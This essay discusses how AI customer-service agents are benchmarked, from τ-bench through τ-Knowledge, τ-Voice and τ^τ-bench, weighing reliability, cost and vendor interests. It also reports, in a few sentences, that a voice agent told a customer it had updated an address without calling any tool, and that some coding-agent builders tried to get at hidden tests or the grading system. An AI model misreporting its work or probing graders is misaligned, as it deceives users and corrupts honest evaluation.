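In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, including Narayanan, emphasise different faults in agent testing. They too worked at Princeton. Narasimhan commented on a draft as a co-author of Reflexion, one of the methods they discuss.

They agree with him that reliability is the main problem. On their blog, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that models could already do many of the tasks people want from an assistant, but not reliably enough to make a successful product. Their example is a flight-booking agent that makes dozens of calls to a model, each with a 2% chance of going wrong. Such an agent would get through 50 calls without a mistake only 36% of the time.

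But Kapoor and colleagues give more weight to cost. A developer can raise an agent's accuracy just by calling the model several times. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, simple methods that do this beat elaborate agents and cost much less. They therefore want every evaluation to control for cost in dollars, which pass^k ignores. This matters less in customer service, where a customer won't sit through several attempts, but a company could still pay for an agent to draft and compare several replies before sending one. Narasimhan has since moved towards their position: Shi and colleagues argue that researchers should judge agents on time and tool calls as well as success.

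Developers who can see the test tasks while they build an agent may tune it to those tasks, even unintentionally, so Kapoor and colleagues want benchmarks to hold some tasks back. On τ-bench, one agent's worked examples included tasks from the test, and Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard dropped that agent's results. Repeated trials don't guard against this, because an agent that has seen the answers can be right every time.

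They also call for standard evaluation methods, because they found that inconsistent methods inflated accuracy on HumanEval and on WebArena, a test of web browsing. The runs missing from τ-bench's averages are a good example of this problem. Narasimhan's list of requirements covers the problem only under the broad headings "reproducible" and "measurable".

### How bad the failures are, and who sets the test

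A pass rate counts all failures equally, so the worse agent can score higher. An agent that fails 10% of the time by handing the customer to a person may be better than one that fails 2% of the time by refunding the wrong people.

The dashboard at Princeton scores severity separately. On the 26 sound airline tasks, one agent with 80.8% accuracy stayed within its constraints 97% of the time, and another with 72.3% accuracy did so 86% of the time. But the more accurate agent's violations were more harmful on average, scoring 0.25 against the other agent's 0.50, where a higher score means less harm. The 0.25 is based on a handful of violations. Any small benchmark will have this problem, because the worst failures are rare and 50 tasks may not produce one.

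Sierra has a commercial interest in what τ-bench counts as failure, and its website files the τ-bench announcements under "Product" and "Thought leadership". It calls the test the "de facto standard" for researchers, model builders and businesses, and says its own experience of deploying agents shaped the latest version. That experience probably makes the tasks more realistic, but it also means a company that sells agents decides what a good agent must do. Kapoor and colleagues warn that a benchmark built for comparing models can mislead a company choosing a product, and a model's τ-bench score doesn't measure how well Sierra's own product works.

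To its credit, Sierra published the code and tasks, which let outsiders find the faulty answer keys and missing runs, and it adopted many of their corrections. Buyers still need to know how well a τ-bench score predicts results with real customers. Sierra is better placed than its critics to find out, because it handles conversations with customers every day.

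## Whether better models or better system design closes the gap

In 2024 Sierra attributed the poor results on τ-bench partly to the design of the agents. The 12 models that Yao and colleagues tested all ran in a simple loop of reading the conversation, sending a message or a tool call, and reading the response. Most used function calling, a model's built-in ability to issue tool calls in a fixed format. One used ReAct instead, which made no significant difference. In its launch post for the benchmark, which Narasimhan co-wrote, Sierra called for "more sophisticated agent architectures", meaning more elaborate software around the model.

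The loops may instead have been fine and the models too weak. The 2024 results fit both explanations because Yao and colleagues did not test elaborate agents.

### CoALA and Sierra's remedies

Narasimhan's general answer to the design question is CoALA, short for Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents, a framework he published with several co-authors in 2024. Princeton NLP's lecture slides trace it back to the production systems of the 1970s. A production is a rule with a condition and an action, like a thermostat's rule to turn on the heating when the room gets cold. Later researchers added four parts to such rules to make fuller architectures, and CoALA describes language agents in terms of the same four:

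- Memory holds what the agent knows, such as the current conversation, the company's policy and records of earlier cases.
- Grounding connects the agent to the outside world, through tool calls and messages to the customer.
- The decision procedure is the routine by which the agent chooses its next action.
- Learning changes the agent's memory in the light of experience, for example by recording that a shop's exchange tool works only once per order.

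A ReAct agent has few of the parts CoALA describes. It keeps the conversation in its context, reasons once before each action, and stores nothing after the call ends. Tree of Thoughts, another method Narasimhan co-developed, has a richer decision procedure. The model proposes and rates several next steps, and a search algorithm picks which to pursue. An agent that had compared "submit the keyboard exchange" with "ask about the other item first" might have served Yusuf Rossi correctly. But CoALA provides a blueprint for agents and a way to classify them, not evidence that agents with more parts work better.

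Sierra's own remedies are its Agent SDK, a programming kit that developers use to declare how an agent should behave, and supervising models that monitor the agent's work. Sierra sells these tools, and its launch post gave no τ-bench score for an agent built with them.

### A customer who has to act

Stronger models have since closed most of the original gap, apparently without elaborate architectures. The clearest case is technical support. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which Narasimhan co-wrote, added a phone company whose customers must act as well as talk. The agent can enable roaming on an account, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode. The simulated customer has 30 tools for reading and changing the phone's settings, and the agent has 13 for the company's records.

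Barres and colleagues wrote a set of small faults, each with code to create it, fix it and check the repair. A program combined the faults into 2,285 tasks, and the team used a balanced sample of 114.

When Barres and colleagues released the telecom tasks in June 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with 49%. GPT-4.1 scored 34%, compared with 74% on the retail tasks and 56% on the airline tasks. To find out why, they removed the customer and gave the agent a summary of the problem and control of the phone. GPT-4.1 then scored 18 points higher and o4-mini 25 points higher, so much of the difficulty lay in guiding another person. They also changed the design by rewriting the policy document as step-by-step workflows, but this helped only slightly.

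Two months later OpenAI released GPT-5, which completed 90% of the telecom tasks by text, according to *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026). That is 56 percentage points more than GPT-4.1, and the new model probably accounts for nearly all of the gain. The top telecom score on *tau-bench*, LLM Reference's page of published results, is now 95.3%.

In September 2026, Sierra's unsigned post *Hyper-τ-bench* called a model's ability to act as a reliable customer-service agent "table stakes now". That fits the average scores on the older tasks, but it is premature as a claim about reliability. A model that averages 90% can be quite inconsistent, and on harder customer-service work the best models still fail more often than they succeed.

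### Rules spread over hundreds of documents

τ-Knowledge, the banking test, is the best example of such work. Agents have to find the bank's rules before they can follow them. Shi and colleagues had language models draw up a structured list of products, fees and procedures, then turn it into the 698 articles. A typical task draws on about 19 articles and needs nearly ten tool calls. Some tools appear only in the articles, so an agent that misses the right one can't do the job at all.

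At release in March 2026, the best agent, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort, completed 25.5% of attempts. When Shi and colleagues gave the agents exactly the documents each task required, the best score, from Claude Opus 4.5, was still only 39.7%. Many agents missed how the rules interact. For instance, the bank rejects a higher credit limit while a dispute is pending, but agents often handled the two requests in the order the customer made them. Others accepted a customer's claim that the bank had approved disputes that were still under review.

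These experiments also allow a rough comparison between the effects of models and system design. When GPT-5.2 searched the articles through a command line, high reasoning effort raised its score from 11.6% to 25.5%. With reasoning effort held high, its score varied by only about two points across four search methods, though Opus 4.5's varied by seven. The command line beat the other methods on average across all the models, but it helped only those capable enough to use it, which excluded older models and GPT-5.2 without reasoning.

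By May, GPT-5.5 led with 37.4% and made about half as many searches as GPT-5.2. Sierra reported that pass^4 had more than doubled, from 9.3% to 20.6%, but 9.3% was the score of the agent with the best average at launch. GPT-5.2 with a different search method had already reached 13.4%, so the best pass^4 rose by about half. GPT-5.5 could also choose between several search methods, while each agent in March had only one, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the model.

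In August, Pinecone, which sells software for organising business knowledge, argued for better system design. *The ceiling was never the model* (2026) reported that an agent using Pinecone's product had the top score on τ-Knowledge, ahead of frontier models alone, and concluded that knowledge matters more than the model. That conclusion is too strong, given how badly agents did in March even when they had the right documents. But Pinecone's product reorganises a company's documents as well as searching them, which may help a model apply the rules.

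### Live speech

τ-Voice turns the 278 airline, retail and telecom tasks into phone calls. The simulated caller speaks in one of seven synthetic voices with various accents, interrupts, and says "mm-hmm" while the agent is talking. The program adds background noise and drops bits of the audio, as a bad line would.

At release in March 2026, xAI's voice system, the best of three, completed 51% of tasks on a clean line and 38% under realistic conditions. GPT-5 completed 85% by text, but GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't reason before it answers, completed 54%. Much of the gap between voice and text may therefore come from the lack of time to reason, since a caller won't wait through a long silence. In the clean-line failures that Ray and colleagues examined, the agents made more errors of logic than of transcription. One agent told the customer it had updated an address when it hadn't called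 any tool.

The systems also failed in different ways. In retail, accents lowered the score of xAI's system by 18 points and Google's by only one. OpenAI's responded reliably but reacted to nearly every cough and "mm-hmm". *DuplexWorld* (2026) reports that Bogavelli and colleagues likewise found no system that was good at both the task and the conversation.

In May, Barres wrote that voice agents had closed most of the gap to non-reasoning text models in about eight months. The March figures support this on clean lines but not on noisy ones. By September, the best voice system in the multilingual study that Narasimhan co-wrote completed 75.1% of tasks. That suggests rapid progress, though the two tests may not be equally hard.

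### New skills or unreliable models?

Most of each drop in these scores comes from testing a new skill, so the low scores don't prove that agents are still unreliable. One model can do very well on one test and badly on the next. Aleph Alpha's Kolibri-1, for example, scored 94.7% on telecom and 38.1% on banking, according to LLM Reference.

The repeated trials on τ-Knowledge support the same conclusion. GPT-5.5's figures are consistent with four attempts at each of the 97 tasks. If so, it succeeded every time on 20 tasks and in only about 21% of its attempts at the other 77. It was inconsistent on some of those 77 but mostly couldn't do them.

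Agents are still inconsistent, however. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Guy, 2026) tested agents on 507 business workflows with software from Microsoft. Claude Opus 5 averaged 66.5%, with a pass^20 of 47.5%, while Kimi K3 averaged 57.4%, with a pass^20 of 17.6%. The models were nine points apart on average but 30 points apart on repeated success, so a better model can be far more consistent as well as more capable. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Cao, 2026), a Salesforce test of 16 complete systems, found that the leaders had similar overall scores but differed sharply in cost and in reliability from one business domain to another. Microsoft and Salesforce also sell agents, but neither has a reason to favor Sierra.

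### Agents that build agents

The most direct evidence for the importance of design comes from τ^τ-bench (pronounced "hyper-tau-bench"), which Narasimhan and three co-authors released in September 2026. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on the job that Sierra's engineers do for clients. The coding agent receives a business's records and has up to eight hours to build a customer-service agent, which then serves simulated customers in tasks the coding agent has never seen.

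Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues made the records messy by breaking each company's policy into single facts, such as the size of a fee, and scattering them through handbooks, emails, chat logs, screenshots and recordings. In some tasks, a simulated client holds facts that appear nowhere else. In others, the client's software has planted defects, or the builder inherits flawed code from an earlier attempt. The finished agent must use models from a fixed list and stay within a budget for each conversation. Its score is the share of customer tasks it completes, minus a penalty for overspending. An agent that runs 30% over budget, for example, loses 30 points.

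There are 53 building tasks in four domains. The best builder was Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, which took about three and a half hours and $42 per build:

| Domain | Building tasks | Claude Opus 5 | Expert-built reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 6 | 55.9% | 82.3% |
| Retail | 6 | 72.8% | 84.0% |
| Telecom | 6 | 48.2% | 93.8% |
| Banking | 35 | 5.9% | 79.8% |
| All | 53 | 23.9% | 82.2% |

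The overall figure depends heavily on banking, which has two thirds of the tasks and 2,969 facts, while each of the other domains has 155 facts or fewer. If the four domains counted equally, Opus 5 would score about 46% and the reference about 85%. The gap is still wide, but a coding agent that can build a retail agent scoring 73%, without help, is a good deal more capable than the overall figure suggests.

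Most of the failures began before architecture became an issue. On the largest banking tasks, the builders searched by keyword and opened fewer than 80 of roughly 1,700 files, so their agents lacked much of the policy. The builders also rarely talked to the client, asking at most four questions when the client alone held 20 to 25 requirements. One builder searched three times for a missing memo and gave up, although the client would have supplied the figure if asked. Builds with no questions averaged 16%, and those with four or more averaged 50%. More careful builders may explain some of that difference, but the missing facts must explain part of it.

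The builders also misjudged their budgets. Twenty-one builds overspent, and ten of them lost their entire score to the penalty. More often, the builders spent too little. Their agents used between 38% and 76% of the budget on average, while the expert's used 96%, and the builders could have spent the difference on stronger models.

In one retail build, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol worked competently but still fell short. It read the handbook, examined the screenshots and got answers from the client on two details. When its first cancellation test failed, it found that the client's software was returning a field under the wrong name. It fixed this, passed all ten of its own tests and submitted after 18 minutes. The agent scored 59.7%, against 85.8% for the reference, because the hidden tasks covered rules that the builder's tests had missed.

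Some builders also tried to get at the hidden tests or the grading system, without success.

### One sentence of advice

About 92% of the builds used a single model in a simple loop, the design that Sierra had found inadequate in 2024. In a separate telecom experiment, Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues gave a builder one sentence of advice on architecture, which was to route each conversation by what the customer wants and to review tool calls. The builder's score rose from 31% to 67%.

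This is the strongest support for Narasimhan's 2024 position, because only the advice changed. But it comes from one domain, and the people who gave the advice already knew which design worked there. The builders didn't recognise the design's value on their own. When one inherited code that already routed conversations this way, it called the routing a defect and replaced it.

Narasimhan and his co-authors also concede a lot to the case for better models. They write that, with no limit on models or cost, giving a frontier model the policy and tools makes "a perfectly good agent". Architecture then matters mainly because companies want to serve millions of customers cheaply. This claim is much narrower than the one in 2024 and more convincing. The distinction between better models and better system design may also disappear, since a stronger model could find the better architecture without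 a hint.

### What the 82.2% measures

Sierra and the researchers describe the reference score differently. Sierra's post attributes the 82.2% to "the same class of model" paired with "an engineer with deep context". The engineer was one of the benchmark's authors and worked from the correct requirements, which the coding agents had to discover, though a reader of the post would naturally assume that the engineer and model did the same job as the agents. Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues call the score an "oracle reference" and say it doesn't represent average human performance.

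The 58-point gap therefore reflects two advantages, knowing what the client wants and knowing how to build it. An engineer starting from the same files might score well below 82.2%. The reference does prove that the tasks are feasible with the available models. With the largest budget, the expert's agent completed 69.9% of tasks across the whole bank, far more than GPT-5.5 did on τ-Knowledge in May. The tasks and models differ, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to system design.

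Each coding agent tried each building task only once, so these results don't show how consistent the coding agents are. The models also date from the summer of 2026, and newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, would probably do better.

### Results from live service

Sierra's commercial success shows that companies will pay for its approach. Its revenue has passed $400 million, and in November 2026 it was raising money at a $30 billion valuation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sierra raises $1.75B at a $30B valuation for AI customer service agents*). The insurer Guardian Life plans to have Sierra's agents handle about a million calls a year about dental benefits (Dina, 2026, *Guardian hands 1 million dental calls a year to Sierra's AI agents*). These figures don't measure how often the agents get things right, or how a simpler agent would do on the same calls.

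On the author page for one of its engineers, *Pedram Razavi*, Sierra credits its own search models with raising resolution rates by up to 16 percentage points over off-the-shelf ones. This is a vendor's best case, and a resolved conversation isn't necessarily a correct one, but the figure suggests that the software around the model matters in practice.

Barres, who works at Sierra, takes a broader view of design than either side of the argument. He writes on his website that in a live service the whole organisation around the model learns, including the people who gather requirements, catch errors and deal with customers. The τ^τ-bench results fit this view well, since the coding agents lost most of their points by not finding out what the business wanted.
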